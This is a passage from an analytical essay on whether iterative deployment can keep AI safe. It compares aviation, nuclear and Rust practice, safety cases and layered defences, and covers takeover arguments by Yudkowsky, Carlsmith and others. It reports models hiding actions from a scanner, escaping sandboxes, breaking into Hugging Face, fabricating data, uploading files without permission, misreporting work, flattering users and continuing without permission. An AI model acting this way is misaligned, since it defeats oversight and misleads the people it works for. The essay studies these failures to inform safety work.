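thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but thought it had mostly treated symptoms. OpenAI had found that the model forgot instructions during long tasks, but he doubted that this was the main problem. The model had hidden what it was doing from a scanner and openly explained why, which suggests that it knew about the restriction and put finishing the task first. A better memory might reduce such behaviour somewhat, but it wouldn't change what the model does when a restriction it remembers stands in its way.

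His criticism also applies to how OpenAI measured its success. The replay measured how much misbehaviour the safeguards caught, not how often the model attempted it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts a month to get round its restrictions and the monitor catches 95 of them, so five succeed. If a later model makes 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches the same share, 50 succeed, and the later model may also be better at avoiding the monitor. A developer that had fixed the underlying fault would see the number of attempts fall. Anthropic has published a rate of attempts, which is more useful. Its Opus 5.5 attempted to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable.

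Later events at OpenAI mostly support thezvi's view. Models got around restrictions to finish a task in the spring, in July and in September, each time through a different gap. GPT-6 Astra also exceeded the limits of its task in AISI's simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These were different models in different settings, so they may not share one fault, but we would expect this pattern if OpenAI had been closing gaps while the models' tendency to look for them remained.

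In practice, though, it is hard to tell a fault from a symptom. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy seems to identify a fault, because it describes changes in the rewards that would produce the behaviour. But the company offered it only as an early assessment, and one could still ask why training on approval produces flattery instead of good advice. Without a theory of how models generalise, a developer can't be sure it has found the underlying fault and not another symptom.

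To check whether different incidents share a cause, a developer could divide them into two groups that look unrelated, such as escaping from sandboxes and hiding mistakes in reports, and use only one group to design a remedy. If the incidents share a cause and the remedy addresses it, the other group should become rarer too. If only the targeted behaviour improves, either the remedy patched a symptom or the two groups have separate causes. Repeated positive results across several models would be some of the best available evidence for a general method.

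### Failures nobody noticed

A record of failures includes only those that somebody noticed. thezvi points out that the models that escaped their sandboxes mostly seem to have done so to finish a task and report the result, which is how people found out. If a model escaped for some other reason and didn't report it, the incident might be missing from the record. OpenAI's accounts contain no sign that this has happened, but they would look much the same if it had.

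Some incidents also take a long time to become public. In September OpenAI disclosed six, the earliest from the previous October. Models had variously hidden mistakes, invented missing data, uploaded files to public sites without asking, and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and it aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. This should shorten the delay between noticing a failure and disclosing it, though it can't help with failures that nobody notices.

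Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to evade monitoring. Such counts are hard to interpret, because a company that improved its monitoring would find more incidents even if its models behaved no worse, and a company with poor monitoring could report very few. Outside investigators can help if they see more than the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so people outside OpenAI may be able to observe its next repair.

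The record of deployed systems can't show what would have happened without release. Defenders of iterative deployment assume that developers would have learned the same lessons later, from more powerful systems and with more harm. Critics assume that developers would have learned most of them through careful laboratory work, with less harm. Testing these assumptions would require comparing OpenAI with a similar company that built the same models but kept them private for longer, and no such company exists. The individual cases support different sides. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before April 2025, since it already knew about the risk, but it learned how persistent its long-horizon model was only by letting people work with it.

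## How other industries keep dangerous systems safe

Both sides look to older industries for evidence because nobody can rerun the past few years of AI with slower releases. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where regulators demand evidence before a new design can operate. His opponents can also cite these industries, because engineers learned much of what they know about aircraft and reactor safety from accidents.

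### Aviation

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that from 1968 to 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. The US Federal Aviation Administration reports that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% over roughly the two decades to 2018.

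Airliners are safe partly because they must be certified before they carry paying passengers. The manufacturer has to convince the regulator that the aircraft meets the standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Tests alone can't show this, so engineers also argue for it from the design. They calculate the load on each part, bend wings in the laboratory until they break, and trace what happens when a pump, wire or sensor fails.

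Certification covers only the failures engineers have thought of, so the law also requires airlines and manufacturers to report certain faults found in service, even when nobody gets hurt. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme that NASA has run since 1976. After a crash, investigators who don't work for the regulator recover the flight recorders and publish what they find. If the design is at fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that model to repair it by a deadline or stop flying it.

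Both stages went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified it in 2017 with a system that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within seconds and correct it. In October 2018 a bad reading triggered the system on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA warned pilots about the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA's analysts had estimated that an unrepaired fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for a similar reason, and another 157 people died. Regulators then grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing changed the system to compare readings from two sensors.

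Aviation therefore gives some support to both sides. Robinson is right that airlines look for evidence of safety before they put a design into service. But that evidence was wrong about the MAX, and people discovered this from crashes. Safety work also continues. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people in the first major US airline crash since 2009. Engineers can schedule the work on a new airliner largely because most of it reuses what they know about metal, engines and pilots, which makes it closer to upkeep than to new research.

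### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators require even more argument in advance. When the American company NuScale asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify a small reactor, its application was about 12,000 pages long. NuScale says the work cost more than $500 million and took two million hours. An applicant must identify possible accidents, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and show by calculation that the plant's safety systems would keep the core cool.

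Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had gone through an earlier version of this process. It failed on 28 March 1979, three months into commercial operation. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A control panel light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC puts the average extra dose to people nearby at about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

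The safety analysis had focused on large, sudden pipe breaks and paid much less attention to how a small leak would look from the control room. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut off the water before they noticed the mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

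Afterwards the NRC required better instruments and training, and stationed more inspectors at the plants. The plants' operators founded an institute to share reports of incidents like the one at Davis-Besse. British regulators make operators review the whole safety argument for a plant at least every ten years, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The Three Mile Island accident is evidence against relying on a single large safety argument made before operation, however thorough. The argument was still useful. Engineers had planned for a melted core, though they didn't expect one, so the reactor had a containment building, which is why the accident did so little harm to anyone outside.

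### Memory-safe languages in Android

Software engineers have come closer to solving a problem once. Memory-safety errors, such as the buffer overflows that seL4's proofs exclude, let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. The older languages C and C++ leave programmers to avoid these errors. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler that builds a program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely. The compiler also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

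Google's security team has published the results of using Rust in Android, the company's phone operating system. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't shrink only because other vulnerabilities became more common.

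Google managed this without rewriting most of the old code. Programmers find and fix errors as code ages, so most vulnerabilities are in new code. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. It therefore wrote a growing share of its new code in safe languages and kept maintaining the rest.

In November 2025 Google reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The error was in code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for something the compiler can't check. Google caught it before release, and a separate protection in Android would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

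Safe Rust code prevents memory-safety bugs as a class. Google still has to review Android's unsafe Rust code and maintain the old code, but nobody has to invent a new defence each time an attacker thinks of a new overflow. Android's other security work continues as before, because a program written in Rust can still have other bugs, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

Rust's designers could rule out a class of memory bugs because they could state exactly what safe use of memory is, and because the compiler reads the whole program. Some protections around AI systems meet both conditions, including CaMeL's control over which actions an assistant can take and OpenAI's Control Room. But nobody has an exact definition of honesty, or a way to read a trained network as a compiler reads a program.

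### The safety case

Many industries require companies to write a safety case, which sets out their reasons for thinking a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies which only had to follow design rules had little reason to think about the dangers of their own plants.

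*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer has to justify. The arguments break it into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those smaller claims. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

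Buhl and colleagues also sketched what a safety case for a chatbot of that time might contain. The objective was to keep the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument was that the system couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacked certain dangerous abilities. The evidence included test results, reports from outside red-teamers and expert opinions on which abilities would be dangerous. The scope covered a model open to anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant flagging suspicious activity to staff.

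The sketch also had an expiry condition. It left a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeded that margin, the developer had to prepare a new case.

Buhl and colleagues offered this only as an illustration and didn't claim that such a case would be adequate. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to support the figure of one in ten million from experience alone, so the case has to rest mostly on argument. The argument from inability works only while models are weak. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody could argue that such models were too unskilled to attack another company. Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to stop working, and said that developers would then have to argue either that their safeguards worked or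 that the model wouldn't misuse its abilities. They added that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably.

Even a long, detailed safety case can be bad. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before and had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

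### What AI researchers left out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. They say engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly proposed arguing that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues think an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests showing it keeps running after taking in a bird are only one part of the argument for its safety.

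Feakins and colleagues also have more technical complaints. In one published sketch, a test result directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why that result is enough. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases became popular because they were more flexible than fixed standards. They also object to writing separate cases for separate stages of training, since a decision at one stage can create a hazard at another.

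Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. If they are right, Greenblatt is criticising weak safety cases, and the Nimrod shows that those are a real danger.

The York criticism of safety cases written at the last minute is convincing, but the engine comparison has a limit. An engine designer knows that a thicker blade is harder to break, whereas an AI developer often can't say which training decision made a model honest, or whether any did. Recording every decision from the first day would help investigators after something went wrong, but developers would still lack a theory connecting those decisions to the model's behaviour.

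### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 move the safety argument to before a developer starts or continues reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of ability. It doesn't claim that its documentation meets that standard, and it gives no date by which it will.

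The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, and to stop work if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit allows. It also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigators could use them like a flight recorder.

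The rules about people may matter more. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the people running the training must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. There must also be a plan to immediately pause every run that relies on the argument if someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. 卜 adds that OpenAI wants developers to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

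A written dissent is a sensible precaution against what happened with the Nimrod, because it gives someone the job of doubting the argument. The duty to pause is the guidelines' closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. By contrast, when Boeing's engineers were too confident about the MAX, the FAA had the legal power to ground it, although it used that power late.

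The guidelines also address only half of the York criticism. AI researchers had written safety cases for release and neglected development, while these guidelines cover reinforcement learning and leave out use by staff and customers. OpenAI filled part of that gap in November, and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it goes to the public. The Insider reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A nuclear operator can spend years on one safety case, so one required for every research job presumably takes much less work.

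### Layers that fail together

Safety cases for AI usually appeal to defence in depth, and a small calculation shows how much such an appeal can hide. Suppose a developer has four layers of protection against a dangerous action by a model, and each layer misses 10% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, all four miss an attempt with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single cause defeats all four layers together. Perhaps they all run on the same computer and the model has taken control of it. The other 99% of the time, the layers still fail independently, so the total probability is

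0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 attempts, 101 now succeed instead of one, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of them.

A fifth layer that misses 10% of attempts would hardly help if the same cause defeats it, because about 1 in 100 attempts would still get through. A layer that misses half of all attempts but fails independently of the others would halve that to about 1 in 200. A developer would therefore do better to add a mediocre monitor that runs on separate hardware than an excellent one that shares hardware with the other four.

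Nuclear engineers learned at Fukushima in 2011 that a single event can disable several backups at once. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the backup generators started as intended. Then a tsunami flooded generators and electrical equipment that were supposed to back one another up, and three reactors melted down.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this problem affects AI alignment methods. They compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. Two techniques train a model on feedback, either from people or from another AI system that follows written principles. Three are ways for people to supervise models that know more than they do. In the first, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of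 a human judge. In the second, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and is meant to outperform it. In the third, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a new model learns from the combined result. The last two techniques are editing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and Bengio's "Scientist AI".

One failure mode is economic. Many techniques impose what Dung and Mai call a safety tax, often a loss of performance, and they fail if developers can't or won't accept it. A company that falls behind a rival might abandon several of them at once. Another failure mode is a sudden jump in a model's ability, which could take it past the level at which several techniques work.

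Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though they also found notable variation. They infer that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The calculation with the fifth layer supports this inference. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, in case the usual training starts producing models that resist being switched off.

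Their study is conceptual, so it can't provide a figure like the 1% in the example, and nobody has measured one for a real developer's safeguards. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the methods it covers. The result is therefore stronger evidence against combining training methods than against OpenAI's arrangement, which puts sandboxes and monitors around the trained model.

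### Rules that assume the work continues

Legislators have mostly treated safety as continuing work. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, and describes it as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the AI system's whole life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimate their severity, take measures against them, and regularly review and update this work.

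Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan, and Article 9 requires them to consider any further risks that the data reveal. Once these rules take effect, a company that tested its hiring software thoroughly in its first year and never checked it again would be breaking the law, even if the software had no faults. Aviation works the same way, with certification first and reports from service then used to revise the design.

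General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, come under separate rules in the Act and a code of practice. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit that code and a California law on the most capable models. OpenAI expects to keep updating the framework as its processes and the rules change. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face two months later came from an internal test.

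In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute writes that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. The institute plans to help companies work out best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements. That makes sense while nobody knows which practices work, but much of aviation's safety record depends on airlines being required to follow airworthiness directives.

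Governments are also starting to take an interest in near misses, as aviation does. In October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The agencies don't count an action as uninstructed if an attacker caused it through prompt injection. This distinction helps investigators find the cause, but it would make the figures a misleading guide to users' losses, since someone whose agent sends money to a stranger loses the same amount whether or not an attacker caused it.

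The British government wants to go further and add the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses to a cybersecurity bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The value of such a law will depend on which companies it covers. At Davis-Besse, the people involved knew what had happened but had no reliable way to tell everyone with a similar reactor. An AI company that finds its agents getting past a sandbox is in much the same position if its rivals use similar sandboxes.

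### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers change their designs much faster than aircraft manufacturers do. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing repaired one system. OpenAI went from the flattering version of GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra in about the same time. An airliner stays in service for decades, so thousands of nearly identical aircraft build up a record that applies to the next flight. A developer that replaces its model every few months has only a short record of each one and has to guess how much of it applies to the next. A review every ten years would be useless, and even the one-year margin in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues looks long.

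Repairs to AI models are also less predictable than repairs to aircraft. Boeing's engineers had written down what the MAX's system should do, so investigators could find the dependence on one sensor, and the engineers could replace it and calculate what would change. GPT-6 Astra's tendency to exceed the limits of a task came from training, not a written design, and training it away may change something else. When OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up, the model also carried on without permission.

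The third difference is that a language model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being tested. Pilots are a partial counterpart in aviation, since they know when an examiner is in the cockpit. Airlines also routinely analyse data recorded on ordinary flights to see how pilots fly when nobody is grading them. Developers can do something similar with records of real use, provided that the models can't tell real use from a test and that the monitoring still catches what matters.

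Some differences make AI easier to keep safe. Crash investigators work from wreckage and a flight recorder, and they can't repeat the flight. An AI developer can keep a record of everything an agent wrote and every command it ran, then restart the same model from just before the failure and try a different safeguard, hundreds of times if necessary. OpenAI did a simple version of this when it replayed the Hugging Face attack with better monitoring. A developer can also withdraw a model from all its customers within hours if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

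## Failures that leave no chance to learn

Developers can replay a failure and try a different safeguard only if people are still able to do so afterward. Some researchers expect that an AI system will one day fail in a way that leaves no one able to do this. If they are right, developers could learn from every earlier failure for years and still be unable to learn from the worst one.

### The first critical try

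Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this argument its best-known form in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In the version that his institute, MIRI, publishes on its website, he writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". This is the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. The argument has three premises:

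1. Someone will eventually build an AI system that could defeat any attempt to correct it.
2. Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to that system.
3. If that system is misaligned, nobody gets to try again.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. He thinks that with unlimited retries they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and that a textbook from a century in the future would probably let them build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thinks they will have to make the critical try with whatever half-understood methods they have at the time.

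His standard for success is low. He would accept a system that did something useful enough to end the danger and had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This standard falls far short of a guarantee. Meeting it would take something closer to a general method, because developers would have to rely on what worked on safe systems, without a trial, for the first dangerous one.

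In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people must do all their learning before any AI system is able to kill everyone, but need the result to work afterward. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't physically reach after launch. Engineers can often repair a probe by sending it new software, but only while it still accepts their commands.

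### Whether one system could defeat everyone

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether there has to be a first critical try. He ties the idea to an AI system having a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. In the standard argument, as he describes it, someone builds a system with this advantage, and from then on people depend on the system not choosing to use it.

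A single AI system might be able to take over alone, or many systems might be able to do so together. They could coordinate, or each could take some power separately, quickly or slowly, until people had none left. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever in a position to take over. For example, if many organisations had capable AI systems and good defences, one rogue system might always be outnumbered. He thinks it would be harder to prevent many systems from being able to take over together while superhuman agents work throughout the economy.

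Yudkowsky expects that having many AI systems would do little to protect people, because he thinks sufficiently intelligent systems would cooperate with one another and leave people out. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated, gives his view some support. But those agents were working on the same kind of task for the same company, so the attack is weak evidence about how systems with conflicting aims would behave.

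Yudkowsky counts a system as dangerous if, for example, it can get onto the internet without permission and then build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. In the attack, OpenAI's agents broke in but did not build anything smarter than themselves, and Hugging Face contained them. AI systems can therefore escape control well before they can defeat everyone. In the time between, people can lose control of a system, notice and recover, but nobody knows how long that period will last.

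### What weaker systems can teach

Developers usually train a model by letting it act and correcting its mistakes. Yudkowsky points out that they can't do this with a mistake that kills them, so good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones. He expects some problems to appear only in the dangerous conditions. A system can't seriously consider overthrowing its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding, and a simulated chance in a laboratory may not produce the same reasoning.

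He also estimates, roughly, that half of alignment problems will first appear after deliberate deception does. This assumes that we know nothing about the order in which the problems appear, and so guess that deception falls in the middle.

In a 2022 reply, Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, said he expected developers to learn about alignment through ordinary research and development. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes his reason, that "we can get a lot of feedback about what works". Developers keep training their systems as they become more capable, so he thought the systems didn't have to go suddenly from weak to dangerous. He also argued that because training favours systems that do impressive things, a system that could design molecular machines would come after others that had done something slightly less impressive,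 and it couldn't easily have hidden all its abilities.

Christiano didn't think this made AI safe, and he put the chance of humans losing control through misalignment at around 20%. But he expected AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they could overpower anyone, whereas Yudkowsky expected both abilities to arrive at about the same time.

Yudkowsky supports his pessimism with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but they invented contraception once they became clever enough. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison. He thought that if a breeder had selected humans for friendliness and checked the results, those humans would quite likely be friendly across the range of behaviour we see today. Breeders and AI developers can both respond to unwanted traits, but neither has seen how the animal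 or system would behave in very different conditions.

*Irretrievability* also quotes the suggestion that AI systems might deceive people before they can do it competently, "giving us some chances to iterate". Since 2022 this has happened, and people have caught models fabricating records, hiding mistakes and giving false accounts of their work. But if Yudkowsky's guess about the order is right, half of the problems could still lie ahead.

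The evidence is mixed on whether remedies carry over from one model to another. The repairs that AI agents found in August 2026 still worked on larger models, but GPT-6.2 Astra lost some of its predecessor's resistance to jailbreaks. If a remedy can weaken between one model and the next, developers have little reason to trust it across a much larger gap. Even if it keeps working on each new model, they will have seen it work only on systems that people could still correct.

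Researchers can try to narrow that gap by producing dangerous behaviour early, in models too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help, but says they would have to predict all the lethal problems, reproduce them in the right form and find remedies that still work on more powerful models. These conditions are fair, but meeting even some of them would leave fewer problems for the critical try.

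### Failures that stay hidden

People can also lose the chance to learn because they never notice what has gone wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth observes that in most fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. He thinks people will probably survive if this works for AI, so he looks for ways it could fail, including some that require neither a sudden jump in ability nor a system that tries to deceive.

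Wentworth thinks training on human feedback removes the faults people see but can favour the ones they miss, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. He thinks the effect is the same as when a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They fix some faults, but they also make the program fail silently, and the customers are no better off. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball by moving in front of it.

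People may also not know what to ask. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it with the world. He never asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing it as a power source would not have prompted him to ask.

Other harms appear too slowly for any test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and people learned what it did to health only after decades of use on a huge scale. The world did eventually correct this mistake, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Wentworth concedes that something killing everyone would attract more attention than lead did. But a slow harm could leave people less able to deal with a later, faster one.

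Finally, trial and error needs a result that someone can measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, a campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but no similar test shows whether the campaigner has helped Bob work out if he should. If AI systems become very good at achieving goals people can measure, such as reported satisfaction, they may do so by making people worse at noticing what they have lost.

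A reader objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. The reader argued that training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it might still make the difference between disaster and survival. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the problems their customers notice, so safety researchers should work on the rest. He thought that relying on trial and error to align AGI would almost certainly fail.

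The reader was right that this is a matter of degree. GPT-4o began flattering users, as Wentworth would predict, but they soon exposed the problem. peralice checked the code and found that Claude Fable 5.2 had misreported its work. In both cases, people had evidence that training hadn't shaped. Developers can deliberately preserve some such evidence, as OpenAI does by trying not to train on a model's chain of thought. Wentworth's argument is much stronger where no such evidence exists.

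### Smooth progress and sudden consequences

OpenAI has defended iteration on the grounds that AI improves gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one leap. It therefore treated its early systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to justify, and at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of misuse. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company argues that if progress is continuous in this way, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

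On the same page, however, OpenAI concedes part of Yudkowsky's argument by calling lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The company also says it might restrict future models to trusted users or release an AI system's outputs instead of the system itself.

thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed with releasing models step by step at that time, but doubted that progress would stay smooth in the ways that matter for safety. He thought OpenAI's own history already contained several abrupt changes, including GPT-4 and o1. He expected more, because a new ability can defeat an old safeguard and make the resulting failure more dangerous at the same moment. A developer that waits for visible harm before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. In his view, iterative deployment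 works only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

He also defended the caution over GPT-2. Nothing terrible happened when OpenAI eventually released the full model, but nobody knew that beforehand, and the company couldn't have recalled the downloads.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one researcher's views rather than the institute's, objects to the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the earlier trend, even if that trend is very steep. OpenAI itself expected AI to begin transforming the world within a few years and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. The researcher replied that predicting such a change wouldn't make it manageable.

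Even slow, steady progress can have sudden consequences. Suppose an attack on a well-defended company takes 100 steps, and an AI agent must get every one right. Its chance of success is its chance of getting a single step right, raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

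Between the second row and the third, the agent's success rate on each step rises by four percentage points, and it goes from almost always failing the whole task to completing it more than a third of the time. A real agent can retry some steps, which makes the change less sharp, but defenders who tracked only completed tasks would still have little warning. They would do better to measure how reliably the agent performs each step. Continuous progress helps people who know what to measure, but it doesn't ensure that harm will grow gradually.

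OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. That shift would be hard to recognise. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage complained that the company's 2025 page subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence that strong may never arrive in time to prevent a failure that nobody survives.

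### Casper's objection to a decisive moment

Stephen Casper rejects the idea of a decisive moment. He thinks it comes from a belief, common in AI safety, that AGI will bring either salvation or the apocalypse. In his reading of history, powerful technologies bring a series of challenges that test how well societies adapt. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a few years in the 1940s, but it didn't take over the world.

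Casper expects transformative AI to spread in the same way. Some developers will then be reckless or malicious, however good the best alignment methods are. Nuclear engineers know how to reliably make reactors produce energy and bombs destroy cities, but nuclear war is still a danger. He therefore puts less weight on alignment research than on governments' ability to oversee AI, transparency and preparing for disasters.

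His argument shows why even a general method might not be enough, since it protects nobody if developers don't use it, but it doesn't show that such a method is unnecessary. Similarly, scientists invented very secure laboratories for studying dangerous viruses, but some researchers still do risky work in less secure ones, so the world needs both the secure laboratories and rules that make people use them.

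The nuclear comparison is weaker as an answer to Yudkowsky. A bomb doesn't pursue goals, so the country that owned the first ones could decline to use them. Yudkowsky fears an AI system that makes this decision itself. And if Casper is right that AI will spread, there will be many critical tries instead of one, and someone could make an irrecoverable mistake on any of them.

### The arithmetic of an endless process

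Suppose each generation of AI systems has some chance of causing a failure from which people can't recover. If p₁ is the chance for the first generation, p₂ for the second and so on, the chance of surviving n generations is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If people have a constant 1% chance of not surviving each generation, they have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of surviving 50 generations and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Even a developer that works hard to keep its risk constant will therefore fail if the process goes on long enough.

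The result is very different if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation. The risks (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on) never add up to more than 2%, however many generations there are. When the individual risks are small, the chance of surviving all of them is close to e raised to minus their sum, so here it stays at or above about e^−0.02, or 98%.

Endless repair is therefore enough only if the risk per generation falls so fast that the sum over all generations stays finite. A risk can shrink towards zero and still fall too slowly. If it is 1% in the first generation, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

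| Chance of irrecoverable failure | Survive 50 generations | Survive 500 generations | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 60% | 0.7% | 0% |
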